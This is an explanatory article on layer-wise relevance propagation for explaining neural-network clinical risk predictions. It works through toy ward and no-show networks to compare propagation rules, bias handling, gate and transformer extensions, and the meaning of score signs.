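# Layer-wise relevance propagation for explaining neural network risk predictions to clinical decision makers

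## Clinical risk models and the request for reasons

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single prediction of a neural network. It takes the network's output for one case, such as a patient's risk of sepsis, and passes it backward through the network until every input variable has a share of it. Positive shares count toward the prediction and negative shares count against it. Researchers first built LRP for photographs, and others have since applied it to clinical risk models, which use a patient's record to estimate how likely a future event is, such as deterioration on a ward or a missed appointment.

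Yang, Tresp and colleagues, in *Explaining Therapy Predictions with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation in Neural Networks*, give the scores for a woman with metastatic breast cancer, whom they call patient A. Their network put the probability that she would receive antihormone therapy rather than chemotherapy at 0.754, and antihormone therapy is what her doctors had in fact prescribed. These are the scores for the fixed facts in her record:

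| Variable | Relevance score | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Bone metastasis | 0.728 | for |
| Age group: old | 0.160 | for |
| Two pregnancies | −0.030 | against |
| Postmenopausal | −0.057 | against |
| Ever had hormone replacement therapy | −0.131 | against |

The next eight items are from her treatment history, and all have small positive scores. The largest is 0.061, for both curative radiotherapy and surgical excision.

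Screens usually show relevance scores as colours, but there is no standard for what each colour means. *Improving healthcare access management by predicting patient no-show behaviour* (Barrera Ferro, Brailsford and colleagues, 2020) uses blue for positive scores and red for negative ones. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* (Horst, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2019) does roughly the reverse, with warm colours for support and cold ones for contradiction. In the ward display designed in *Explainable artificial intelligence model to predict acute critical illness* (Lauritsen, Kristensen and colleagues, 2020), red marks unusually high readings, blue marks unusually low ones, and dot size shows relevance. A clinician who moves between such screens without checking the legend could mistake a factor that supports a prediction for one that contradicts it.

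A list like patient A's involves three separate claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that bone metastasis affected the network's output, and the second is that it matters medically for this woman's treatment. The third, which a hospital assumes when it installs the display, is that an oncologist who sees the list will choose better than one who sees only the probability. Any of these can be true while the others are false. For example, if the network relies on a medically irrelevant variable, a list that correctly explains the network's output will still describe the patient poorly.

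Clinicians want reasons for a model's predictions because they have to justify decisions to colleagues and patients, as Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2023) point out in *Explainable AI for Clinical Risk Prediction*. Given the reasons, they can also often recognise when a model has picked up noise or the wrong feature. The legal argument for explanations is less certain. Yang and colleagues, writing before the European Union's data protection regulation took effect in May 2018, expected it to oblige clinics to explain algorithmic proposals. Mesinovic and colleagues cite legal scholars who doubt this, because lawmakers seem to have deliberately left an explicit right to explanation out of the final text.

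### From patient variables to a probability

A neural network consists of many small sums. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies every input it receives by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and adds one more constant, the bias. In most modern networks the neuron then applies a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive sum as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. Neurons that sit between the inputs and the output form the hidden layers. The last neuron skips the ReLU, and its sum is the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A fixed formula turns the logit *z* into a probability:

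p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of zero gives a probability of one half, a logit of 2 gives 0.88, and a logit of −2 gives 0.12.

The inputs must also be numbers, so categories have to be converted. One-hot encoding turns a categorical variable into several 0/1 variables, exactly one of which is 1. Yang and colleagues split age into three groups, so each patient has three age variables. For patient A, the variable "age group: old" is 1 and the other two are 0.

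An invented ward model with three 0/1 inputs is small enough to follow by hand. Let P be 1 if the patient's pulse is fast, F be 1 if the patient has just come back from physiotherapy, and A be 1 if the blood level of the protein albumin is low. Two hidden neurons feed the output:

h₁ = ReLU(2P − 2F)

h₂ = ReLU(P + A − 0.5)

logit = h₁ + 2h₂ − 3

For a patient with a fast pulse and low albumin who has not been to physiotherapy, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1.5. The logit is 2 + 3 − 3 = 2, and the predicted risk of deterioration is 88%.

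### Why a regression can be read and a network cannot

Logistic regression, the standard tool for clinical risk scores, has no hidden layer. Its logit is a weighted sum, b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and so on, so each variable's contribution is its weight times its value, as Horst and colleagues note. Each weight also has the same meaning for every patient. In the regression that Barrera Ferro and colleagues fitted to oral-health appointments, a Sunday slot multiplies the odds of attending by 3.5, whoever the patient is.

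Nothing in the ward model plays that part. Here it is for four patients, all with low albumin:

| Pulse | Physiotherapy | Logit | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No | −2 | 12% |
| Fast | No | 2 | 88% |
| Normal | Yes | −2 | 12% |
| Fast | Yes | 0 | 50% |

A fast pulse adds 4 to the logit of a patient who has been lying in bed but only 2 to the logit of one who has just been exercising. Physiotherapy lowers the predicted risk if the pulse is fast and has no effect if it is normal. These interactions are sensible, and hidden layers are meant to capture them, but they leave no single coefficient for "fast pulse". The pulse affects the output through two hidden neurons, and the ReLU can set a neuron's output to zero depending on the other inputs.

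A person can check every route from input to output in a network with two hidden neurons, but Yang and colleagues point out that the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. In a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, 10,000 routes connect each input to the output. Yang and colleagues' model takes 199 fixed variables per patient and 189 more for every event in the treatment history.

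One response is to use a model without hidden layers. Mesinovic and colleagues want researchers to ask first whether a simpler, readable model would perform as well, and sometimes it does. Horst and colleagues trained several models to recognise 57 healthy people from the forces their feet exerted on the ground. A linear model got every case right, while the best of the networks they report reached 99.2%. In such cases the clinic can have reasons without giving up accuracy. In other data the network performs clearly better, as it did in predicting missed appointments in Bogotá, and the clinic has to choose between accuracy and readability. LRP is one of the methods that try to avoid this choice by leaving the trained network unchanged and adding an explanation afterwards. Mesinovic and colleagues warn that such explanations come with no performance guarantee and may be another source of error.

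### One prediction or the whole model

The scores for patient A are a local explanation, meaning that they explain one prediction. A global explanation, such as a set of regression coefficients, summarises what a model relies on across many patients. LRP scores are local, but researchers often pool them. Lauritsen and colleagues average each variable's scores over all the patients who developed the illness, and Yang and colleagues count how often each variable came out as relevant among their test patients.

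The global ranking of variables can look very different from the ranking for one patient. Yang and colleagues counted how often each variable supported antihormone therapy. The most frequent was the absence of neoadjuvant treatment (drugs given before surgery) as the first therapy, followed by a positive oestrogen receptor status. Bone metastasis, which had by far the largest score for patient A, is not among the ten most frequent variables, and only one of those ten, old age, is among her top-ranking features. An oncologist who knew only the global ranking would have a fair idea of how the model treats the cohort but almost no idea why it gave this woman 0.754. Equally, a single patient's scores don't show what the model will do with the next patient.

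### Who reads the scores, and what they must decide

Doctors and nurses on a hospital ward must decide whether to call a senior colleague, take blood cultures or move a patient to closer monitoring. Lauritsen and colleagues built their system for this setting from the records of 163,050 hospital admissions in Denmark. One of its displays shows a patient at 76.2% risk of sepsis with the ten most relevant of 33 measurements, headed by fast breathing, a fast pulse and low albumin. The researchers argue that a high score alone does not lead to targeted treatment, which begins once the clinician understands which measurements raised the score. Clinicians also need the list because most alarms 24 hours before onset would be false. Sepsis occurred in only 2.44% of the admissions, and the model's precision that early, averaged over the possible alarm thresholds, was about 8%. Clinicians therefore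 need grounds for dismissing an alarm at least as often as grounds for acting on one, and can usually check them at the bedside by counting breaths or repeating a measurement.

The oncologist has more time and faces a different decision, which of two therapies to give. The patients in the study by Yang and colleagues had tumours that respond to hormones and lack the growth-factor receptor HER2, a group for which physicians often disagree about antihormone therapy and chemotherapy. A clinician who re-evaluated 69 of the test cases chose the recorded therapy in 75.4% of them, while the network's prediction matched it in 81.2%. But the recorded therapy is what some doctor prescribed, and the study did not test whether it was the better treatment. The network's 0.754 therefore estimates what doctors would do with a patient like this one. A positive score for bone metastasis is a reason to expect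 a prescription, but it is not evidence that the drug will work, because the model was not trained to predict that.

A clinic manager may never meet the patient. Barrera Ferro and colleagues worked with managers who had to decide which patients should get a text message or a more personal intervention. Predictions of missed appointments can also guide overbooking, the practice of giving out more appointments than there are slots. An unnecessary reminder does little harm, but overbooking on a wrong prediction leaves two patients waiting for one slot. The most helpful reasons for a manager point to something the clinic can change, such as the length of the wait for an appointment, rather than something it can't, such as a patient's age.

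### Where LRP came from, and its rivals

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced LRP to show which pixels of an image led a classifier to its decision, for example "cat" or "no cat". They required the relevance in each layer to add up to the output being explained, a property called conservation. They intended positive scores to mean evidence for the presence of the object and negative scores to mean evidence against it. They tested the method on photographs, handwritten digits and artificial images of geometric shapes. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *What is relevant in a text document?*, applied it to text, scoring each word of a newsgroup post as evidence for or against a topic. The clinical studies then applied it to diagnoses, laboratory values and appointment dates.

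LRP's early advocates were arguing against an older technique, sensitivity analysis, which scores a variable by how steeply the output changes when that variable changes a little. The score is usually the square of this slope, or gradient. Arras and colleagues use a picture of a car to explain the difference. Sensitivity analysis finds what would make the image more or less of a car, while LRP finds what makes it a car. In the ward model, the gradients for the patient at 88% risk are 4 for pulse, −2 for physiotherapy and 2 for albumin. Squaring them gives 16, 4 and 4, so a physiotherapy session that never took place gets the same score as an albumin result that really was low. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) makes the same objection for images, arguing that a feature should count as relevant only if the classifier reacts to it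 and it is present.

LRP is one of several attribution methods, which give each input variable a share of one prediction. Three others are often discussed alongside it.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) scores each of the patient's variables using a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It reveals the variables one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages each variable's changes over all possible orders. The scores add up to the difference between this patient's output and the average output for a chosen background group.

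Integrated gradients moves all the variables in a straight line from a chosen baseline patient's values to the actual patient's values. Each variable's score is its average gradient along that path times its change in value, and the scores add up to the difference in output between the patient and the baseline.

**Gradient × input** multiplies each variable's value by the gradient at the patient's input values. It needs only one backward pass through the network, but its scores may not add up to the output when the network has biases.

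A clinician is probably more likely to encounter SHAP than any of the other methods. Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, found that it was the dominant explanation method in their field.

The methods can give different results, even on a network with two hidden neurons. For the ward patient at 88%, SHAP and integrated gradients both assign 3.5 to the fast pulse and 1.5 to the low albumin, if the comparison is a patient with all three variables at zero. Gradient × input assigns 4 and 2, which add up to 6, although the logit is 2. LRP's result depends on the propagation rule, the formula for sharing a neuron's relevance among the neurons feeding it.

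## How LRP divides a prediction among the inputs

The original propagation rule works by simple proportion. It sends a neuron's relevance back to the inputs in the proportions in which they made up the neuron's total. An input that supplied three quarters of the total gets three quarters of the relevance. Write aᵢ for the output of neuron i (or the value of input variable i), wᵢⱼ for the weight on its connection to neuron j in the next layer, and bⱼ for neuron j's bias. The total at neuron j, with k running over all the neurons that feed it, is

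zⱼ = Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ + bⱼ

and neuron i collects a share from every neuron j that it feeds:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, call this the basic rule, or LRP-0. The share depends on both activation and weight because a feature can be present in a case without the network using it, and a large weight has no effect when the feature is absent.

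### A worked example

An invented network for predicting no-shows, appointments that patients miss without cancelling, has three 0/1 inputs. L is 1 if the patient booked long in advance, F is 1 if the appointment falls on a Friday, and A is 1 if the patient is over 50. It has two hidden neurons and no biases:

h₁ = ReLU(2L + F − A)

h₂ = ReLU(−L + 3A)

logit = 1.5h₁ − h₂

For a patient over 50 with a Friday appointment booked long ago, all three inputs are 1. Both hidden neurons then have the value 2, the logit is 3 − 2 = 1, and the predicted risk of a no-show is 73%.

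The backward pass starts from the explained output, here the logit of 1. That total consists of 3 from h₁ and −2 from h₂, so h₁ gets a relevance of 3 and h₂ gets −2. Each hidden neuron then divides its relevance among the inputs:

| Variable | From h₁ | From h₂ | Relevance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long lead time (L) | 2/2 × 3 = 3 | −1/2 × −2 = 1 | 4 |
| Friday (F) | 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Over 50 (A) | −1/2 × 3 = −1.5 | 3/2 × −2 = −3 | −4.5 |

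The scores add up to 1, as do the relevances of the hidden neurons, so the rule has conserved the logit at each layer. Lead time gets an extra 1 from h₂ because a long lead time lowers h₂, and a higher h₂ lowers the no-show logit. Bach and colleagues point out that the sign flips in this way whenever an input's contribution has the opposite sign to the total of the neuron it feeds.

The individual scores are several times larger than the output they explain. Conservation allows this because it restricts only their sum. It doesn't determine their signs either, which Bach and colleagues show by dividing a linear model's output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. Applied to 4, 1.5 and −4.5, this method gives 0.4, 0.15 and 0.45. These scores also add up to 1, but they make being over 50 look like the main reason to expect a no-show. Bach and colleagues therefore define LRP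 as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy, so choosing a rule requires other criteria.

### Why the basic rule equals gradient × input

The gradients of the no-show logit at this patient's values are 4 for lead time (1.5 × 2 + 1), 1.5 for Friday and −4.5 for age (−1.5 − 3). Every input is 1, so gradient × input gives 4, 1.5 and −4.5, the same scores as LRP.

This is no coincidence. Suppose that the relevance of each neuron in some layer is its output times a factor, Rⱼ = aⱼcⱼ. At the logit this is true with a factor of 1. An active ReLU neuron passes on its total unchanged, so aⱼ equals zⱼ, and the zⱼ in the denominator of the rule cancels:

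Rᵢ = aᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼcⱼ

The relevance of each neuron in the layer below is therefore also its output times a factor. To get this factor, LRP multiplies the weight of each connection to the layer above by the factor of the neuron it leads to, then adds the results. This is the chain rule, which software uses to compute gradients. Inactive neurons contribute nothing to either the relevance or the gradient calculation. At the input layer, each variable's factor is its gradient, so its score is its value times its gradient.

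The scores add up to the logit because the network has no biases. Doubling all its inputs doubles its output, so the output changes linearly from zero as the inputs are scaled from zero to the patient's values. Multiplying each input by its gradient and adding the results therefore gives the whole logit.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, state this equivalence for ReLU networks without biases and warn that it fails with biases or with different rules in different layers. Whether biases break it depends on how they are handled. If zⱼ includes the bias, as in the formula above, the terms still cancel and the scores still match gradient × input, but they no longer add up to the output.

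A hospital that uses LRP with the basic rule in every layer is therefore using the equivalent of gradient × input, with the same weaknesses. In deep networks the gradient can change erratically between nearly identical inputs, and Samek and colleagues recommend reserving the basic rule for simple functions, such as the top layers of a network. The other rules trade the exact match with the gradient for steadier scores.

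### Relevance that no patient variable receives

Most trained networks have biases, and a bias receives a share of a neuron's relevance like any other term in the sum. According to Bach and colleagues, the neuron's inputs together receive its relevance times (1 − b/z), where b is the bias and z is the full sum, including the bias.

This effect can be large, as in the ward model from the previous section, which has an output bias of −3. For the patient with a fast pulse and low albumin, the logit is 2 and the factor is 1 + 3/2 = 2.5. The hidden neurons therefore receive 5 units of relevance from an output of 2, and the bias receives the other −3. One layer further down, another bias receives −1. In the end, the fast pulse has a relevance of 4, the low albumin has 2, and the biases together have −4.

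Some implementations avoid this by leaving the bias out of the total, as Yang and colleagues do in their formula. Arras and colleagues instead divide each bias equally among the neuron's inputs. Both methods restore the sum, with different results for the same patient:

| Treatment of biases | Fast pulse | No physiotherapy | Low albumin | Biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias keeps its share | 4 | 0 | 2 | −4 |
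| Bias left out of the total | 1.4 | 0 | 0.6 | – |
| Bias divided equally | 1.33 | −0.17 | 0.83 | – |

In the last row, a physiotherapy session that never took place gets a negative score because it is one of the three inputs that share a bias. The first row is the easiest to defend, but only if the screen shows the biases on a separate line. Without that line, a clinician sees 6 units of evidence for a logit of 2. Models of rare events often need strongly negative biases to keep the predicted risk of an average patient low, so in clinical use the omitted bias contribution may well be larger than the score of any input.

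### Rules that steady the scores

Dividing by zⱼ causes trouble when strong contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron's total of 0.01 consists of 3 and −2.99, the shares are 300 and −299. When the pass starts from a logit of 0.01, the tiny relevance cancels the tiny total and the scores stay moderate. When it starts from the probability, as in the study by Yang and colleagues, the relevance to be divided is about 0.5, and the two scores are about 150 and −150. The ε rule (epsilon rule) adds a small constant to move the denominator away from zero:

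Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ))) · Rⱼ

The constant ε absorbs some of the relevance. In the no-show network, setting ε to 0.5 at the output step raises the denominator from 1 to 1.5. The hidden neurons then receive 2 and −1.33 instead of 3 and −2, so a third of the relevance is lost. Applying the basic rule at the step below gives final scores of 2.67, 1 and −3, which add up to 0.67. Every score shrinks by the same factor, so their order and signs are unchanged.

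In hidden layers, the ε rule does change the proportions. With the same ε of 0.5, a neuron with a total of 0.5 loses half its relevance, while one with a total of 4.5 loses a tenth. Samek and colleagues consider this a benefit because it removes neurons whose evidence is weak or contradictory and leaves a shorter list of relevant inputs.

The values of ε in use differ by a factor of ten thousand. Yang and colleagues set ε to 0.0001, which would barely reduce the 150 in the example above, and Arras and colleagues set it to 0.01. Both also return the absorbed relevance to the inputs in equal parts, so that none is lost. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, which applies LRP to microscope images of tissue, uses an ε of 1 in the classification layer, which would absorb half the logit in the no-show network.

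The γ rule (gamma rule) takes a different approach and strengthens the positive weights before dividing. With wᵢⱼ⁺ for a weight that counts only if it is positive, the rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ aₖ(wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺)) · Rⱼ

Any bias is added to the sum in the denominator and treated the same way. Larger positive terms make a denominator near zero less likely, so the scores are less extreme in both directions. With γ = 1 in both layers, the no-show scores are 1.3, 0.6 and −0.9, which still add up to 1.

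The αβ rule (alpha-beta rule) divides the positive and negative contributions separately, each by its own total, and then weights the two parts:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α · (aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / Σₖ(aₖwₖⱼ)⁺ − β · (aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁻ / Σₖ(aₖwₖⱼ)⁻) · Rⱼ

Here α − β = 1, and each bias is included in the total that matches its sign. The terms in each denominator all have the same sign, so they can't cancel. The person running the explanation also decides how much weight negative evidence gets. With α = 2 and β = 1, the no-show scores are 3.67, 1.33 and −4.

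Papers write the formula differently, so anyone copying settings from one should check which version it uses. In 2015, Bach and colleagues wrote the rule with a plus sign and α + β = 1, so a β of 1 in today's version is −1 in theirs. They also give an example in which α and β are both one half. In their formula, those values would give the input for being over 50 a score of +0.5, the highest of the three inputs, even though it lowers the logit.

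### When the largest score vanishes

With α = 1 and β = 0, the αβ rule ignores negative contributions. In the no-show network, the output sends all of its relevance of 1 to h₁, because h₂ has a negative weight. Age also has a negative weight into h₁, so h₁ divides the 1 between lead time and Friday in the ratio 2 to 1.

| Rule | Lead time | Friday | Over 50 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4 | 1.5 | −4.5 | 1 |
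| ε = 0.5 at the output, basic below | 2.67 | 1 | −3 | 0.67 |
| γ = 1 | 1.3 | 0.6 | −0.9 | 1 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 3.67 | 1.33 | −4 | 1 |
| Positive-only (α = 1, β = 0) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |

Age has the largest score under the basic rule and a score of zero under the positive-only rule. The network is the same in both cases, and both explanations conserve the logit equally well. The same patient at 50 or under would have a logit of 4.5 instead of 1, but a manager who saw only the bottom row would conclude that age played no part in the prediction.

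Lauritsen and colleagues used the positive-only rule in a hospital early-warning system designed for clinicians, which they tested only on past admissions. They describe the rule as standard for networks with ReLU neurons. They note that, apart from its restriction to positive weights, it resembles the explanation of a linear model, in which each input's score is its weight times its value. If the inputs are never negative, this restriction makes every score zero or positive, so the display would show clinicians on a ward which inputs support an alarm, but not which count against it.

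The rule of removing negative contributions makes more sense for photographs, for which researchers developed it. A deep image network has many layers in which positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, and removing the negative ones shows more clearly where the object is. In a risk model with a few dozen named variables, negative contributions are informative because they identify protective factors.

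### Rules for the first layer and for mixed networks

The rules so far suit layers whose inputs are outputs of ReLU neurons, which are never negative. Patient data need not be like that. A laboratory value measured from the average can be negative, and a pixel has a lowest and a highest possible value. Samek and colleagues list two rules for the first layer. The w² rule is for inputs that can take any value. It divides relevance by squared weights:

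Rᵢ = Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ² / Σₖ wₖⱼ²) · Rⱼ

The formula doesn't contain the input's value, so a variable gets the same share of a neuron's relevance whether its value is high, low or zero. Applying this rule to the first layer of the no-show network and the basic rule to the output step gives scores of 1.8, 0.5 and −1.3.

The zᴮ rule is for inputs with known limits. It replaces each contribution aᵢwᵢⱼ in the basic rule, above and below the line, with

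xᵢwᵢⱼ − minᵢ · wᵢⱼ⁺ − maxᵢ · wᵢⱼ⁻

where minᵢ and maxᵢ are the lowest and highest values that input xᵢ can take, and wᵢⱼ⁻ is the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise. A 0/1 variable can then earn relevance by being absent. In the ward model, physiotherapy has a weight of −2 in the neuron h₁, and its absence contributes 0 − 0 + 2 = 2, exactly as much as the fast pulse. The basic rule would give it nothing.

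Medical records mix these types of input, and the rules don't handle the mix well. Yang and colleagues found the scores much harder to explain when they combined numerical variables with 0/1 variables, even after rescaling the numerical ones. They therefore grouped the values of age and three tumour measurements into categories, so that the network had only 0/1 inputs.

Some layers need no new formula. If a layer passes on only the largest of several values, that value gets all the relevance. If the layer chooses among the hours of a day, for example, the hour with the strongest signal would get the whole day's relevance. A layer that takes an average counts as an ordinary layer with equal weights.

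Most users combine rules. Samek and colleagues suggest the ε rule near the output and the γ or αβ rule in the layers below, where a deep image network is most erratic, but Sarpong and Commey place the γ rule in the upper layers. The settings also vary with the type of layer. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, used a γ of 130 in one kind of layer and 0.001 in another to explain a single image network. Two hospitals can both report using LRP on the same model and still show their staff different reasons, because they chose different rules or settings.

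### The Taylor argument behind the rules

The LRP rules began as reasonable ways to share out relevance, and a theory for them came later. The theory uses the first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen reference point by its value there plus one term per variable. Each term is the variable's change from the reference point times the gradient there. If the function is zero at the reference point, the terms add up to roughly the function's value and can serve as relevance scores.

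Applying this once to a whole deep network works badly. Bach and colleagues note that the nearest point at which the output is zero may look the same as the original image, so the difference between them explains nothing. Other such points lie far from any realistic data, where the network's behaviour is unpredictable.

Deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies the Taylor expansion to one neuron at a time. It assumes that a neuron's relevance is approximately its output times a constant, and that the reference point lies where the neuron is active. The ReLU is linear in that region, so the expansion has no error.

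Each rule then corresponds to a reference point. For the basic rule, all the neuron's inputs are zero at this point, which Samek and colleagues consider too far from the actual case. The ε rule moves the point closer. With ε = 0.5 at the output of the no-show network, both hidden neurons are at a third of the patient's values at the reference point. The logit there is one third, which equals the relevance that ε absorbs.

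The positive-only rule lowers only the inputs with positive weights until the neuron's total reaches zero. For h₁, this produces a comparison patient who is over 50, with lead time and Friday both at one third. No real patient could have that Friday value, because an appointment is either on a Friday or not. The theory shows that the arithmetic is consistent, but not that the comparison makes sense for a patient.

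The assumption of a constant factor is also open to doubt. Samek and colleagues argue that the factor hardly varies because it depends on the other neurons only through sums, in which each neuron has little effect. That is plausible in a wide network but not in a small one. Under the positive-only rule, h₁ in the no-show network gets a relevance of 1, or 0.5 times its output. If h₂ were 1 instead of 2, the logit would be 2 and the factor would double, even though h₁ stayed the same.

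Deep Taylor decomposition covers the basic, ε and γ rules and both first-layer rules, but only the positive-only case of the αβ rule. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) covers the rest of the αβ rule for ReLU networks with a different argument. It describes the backward pass as a game in which two players trace routes from the output to the inputs, switching turns at each negative contribution. When both play their best strategies, the difference between their traffic at an input, multiplied by the network's output, equals the αβ score. This gives the whole family of αβ rules an exact mathematical meaning, but it doesn't determine which α and β a clinic should use.

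### Patient histories and gates

Yang and colleagues' model is a recurrent network. Unlike the networks described so far, which take all their inputs at once, it processes a patient's history one event at a time and carries a summary, the hidden state, from each event to the next. The backward pass starts at the last event, where it divides relevance between that event's variables and the previous hidden state, and then repeats this for each earlier event. The histories in their data were short, with three events on average and 15 at most.

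Their network is a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a recurrent network that controls its memory with gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the patient's data and multiplies by a signal. A gate of 0.25 lets a quarter of the signal through. The rules above divide sums, so they don't cover the product of a gate and a signal.

Yang and colleagues solve the problem by treating the gate as a weight. The gated value then has only one input, the signal, and the basic rule gives that input a share of

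(signal × gate) / (signal × gate) = 1

The signal receives all the relevance and the gate receives none. The justification is that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass, by controlling how much of the signal got through.

This conserves relevance, but it hides the inputs that control the gate. Suppose that a no-show model computes a signal from the lead time and a gate from whether the patient confirmed by text message. If a confirmation lowers the gate to 0.25, it removes three quarters of the signal and may well decide the prediction. Along this route, the confirmation gets a score of zero and lead time gets all the relevance, even though the clinic would most want to know about the confirmation. The all-or-nothing split is a convention, and any method that gives each variable its own share has difficulty with products because their factors only matter jointly.

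### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain many more products. A transformer divides its input into tokens, such as words, image patches or events in a record. It updates each token with a weighted average of values from the others. It computes these attention weights from the tokens, using a function called softmax that makes the weights positive and add up to one. It also rescales each token by its own mean and spread, a step called layer normalisation. Both steps depend on the input in ways that break conservation under the older rules.

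An early fix, conservative propagation, treats the attention weights and the rescaling as constants, fixed at what they were for this input. This leaves a weighted sum, and relevance passes only through the value vectors. The same solution is used for LSTMs, and it has the same drawback, since it doesn't explain why the network attended to one token rather than another.

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, repairs that. Where the network multiplies attention weights by values, each product's share of the relevance goes half to the weight and half to the value. The half that reaches the weights then continues through the softmax. Lee and Millan Arias restate the rule for this step. If xᵢ is the raw attention score of token i, sᵢ its weight after the softmax and Rᵢ the relevance of that weight, the raw score receives

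xᵢ · (Rᵢ − sᵢ · Σₖ Rₖ)

Relevance is only approximately conserved here. If two tokens have raw scores of 2 and 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. When a relevance of 1 arrives at the first weight, only 0.24 reaches its raw score, and the remaining 0.76 is lost.

Rules made for transformers clearly matter. Lee and Millan Arias hid parts of images in order of relevance. On a vision transformer, gradient × input scored −0.003, hardly better than a random order (−0.023), while AttnLRP scored 1.46. It is less clear that sending relevance through the softmax helps, because their own method skipped the softmax and did equally well in that experiment. *Playing the Network Backward* also sends relevance through the values only. Letting ordinary gradients flow through the whole attention block instead lowered its score for how well relevance lands on the pictured object from 0.711 to 0.624.

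Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, found another place where relevance is lost. A transformer has no built-in representation of token order, so it needs separate information about each token's position. In the simplest design, the network adds a position vector P to the vector E that describes the token. Earlier rules gave the position no relevance of its own. Bakish and colleagues split the relevance of each component of the sum between E and P in proportion to their values. If E is 3 and P is 1 in a component with a relevance of 0.8, the token gets 0.6 and the position 0.2. Many newer models build position into the attention step of every layer, so the method collects positional relevance from each layer in those models.

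On a language model that classified film reviews, the new rules reduced the error in one removal test by 14.5% compared with AttnLRP. Scores from position alone did nearly as well as AttnLRP in most of the tests on such models. This could matter for patient records, because a fever before an operation means something different from a fever after it. But the final step adds up only the positive parts of the scores, so it leaves out any position that counts against the prediction, much as the positive-only rule left out age.

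Existing LRP software attaches its rules to whole building blocks, such as an attention layer, so each new design needs new code. The AttnLRP software, for example, requires a modified copy of every model it supports. Lee and Millan Arias introduce DynamicLRP, which attaches rules to elementary operations such as addition and multiplication, of which there are far fewer. The main obstacle was that standard software doesn't store the two terms of an addition, since gradients don't require them. DynamicLRP therefore waits to divide the relevance between the terms until it has recovered their values from further down the network.

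Its rules for 47 operations covered 31,440 of the 31,465 steps in 15 models, including image, speech and language models. On the vision transformer, it processed 9.7 images per second, compared with 6.0 for AttnLRP, but needed more memory.

Coverage only means that a rule exists for each step. For additions, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance by the absolute size of the two terms. In the no-show network, where h₁ contributes 3 and h₂ contributes −2 to an output of 1, this would give h₁ a relevance of 0.6 and h₂ 0.4. Both are positive, although h₂ lowers the risk. Bach and colleagues used the same kind of division in 2015 to show that conservation alone can produce a misleading explanation.

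## What a positive or negative score means

A plus sign next to "over 50" on a no-show display could mean that being over 50 raised the logit of the class named on the screen, supported whichever class the network predicted, or raised the patient's predicted risk. These readings agree when the named class is the unwelcome outcome and the network predicts that outcome. For other patients they can differ, and the reader can't tell from the score alone which one applies.

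The named class can be a neutral outcome. For patient A, the plus sign next to bone metastasis counts toward antihormone therapy, which is neither good nor bad in itself. The named class can also differ from the predicted class. In *On the Explanation of Machine Learning Predictions in Clinical Gait Analysis*, Slijepcevic, Horst and colleagues (2020) trained models on walking data from 132 patients with gait disorders and 62 healthy controls. They started the backward pass from each person's true class, so warm colours mark whatever supports the recorded diagnosis. If the model misclassifies a knee patient as healthy, the warm colours still show the evidence for a knee disorder. This suited their aim of finding out what the models had learned about each disorder, but a clinician with a new patient has no recorded diagnosis to start from.

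### Starting from the logit or the probability

A second patient in the no-show network from the previous section is over 50 and has a recently booked Friday appointment (L = 0, F = 1, A = 1). For this patient, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 3, so the logit is −3 and the risk of a no-show is 4.7%. Age is the only input that contributes to h₂, so it gets all the relevance. The score for being over 50 is −3 if the backward pass starts from the logit and +0.047 if it starts from the probability.

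The sign flips because the rule divides by a negative total. The share of h₂ is −3 divided by −3, or 1. Multiplying this share by the logit restores the minus sign, but multiplying it by the probability can't, because probabilities are never negative. A manager who sees +0.047 under the heading "no-show" would conclude that being over 50 makes this patient more likely to miss the appointment, when the patient's age is the whole reason the predicted risk is low.

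In a network with a single logit *z*, starting the propagation from the probability *p* instead of *z* multiplies every score by *p/z*. For the patient at 73%, this factor is 0.73, so the scores shrink from 4, 1.5 and −4.5 to 2.92, 1.10 and −3.29 and keep their signs. Below 50%, *z* is negative, so every sign flips. A plus sign therefore means "raises the risk" for patients above 50% and "lowers the risk" for patients below it, so it marks support for the predicted class. When the outcome is rare, most patients are below 50%. In a well-calibrated model with an average risk of 2.44%, the rate of sepsis in the Danish admissions, fewer than 5% of patients can have a risk of 50% or more.

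The score for being over 50 depends on the explained output as follows:

| Explained output | Value | Score for "over 50" | Here, a plus sign means |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-show logit | −3 | −3 | higher no-show risk |
| Attendance logit | 3 | 3 | lower no-show risk |
| No-show probability | 0.047 | 0.047 | lower no-show risk |
| Attendance probability | 0.953 | 0.953 | lower no-show risk |
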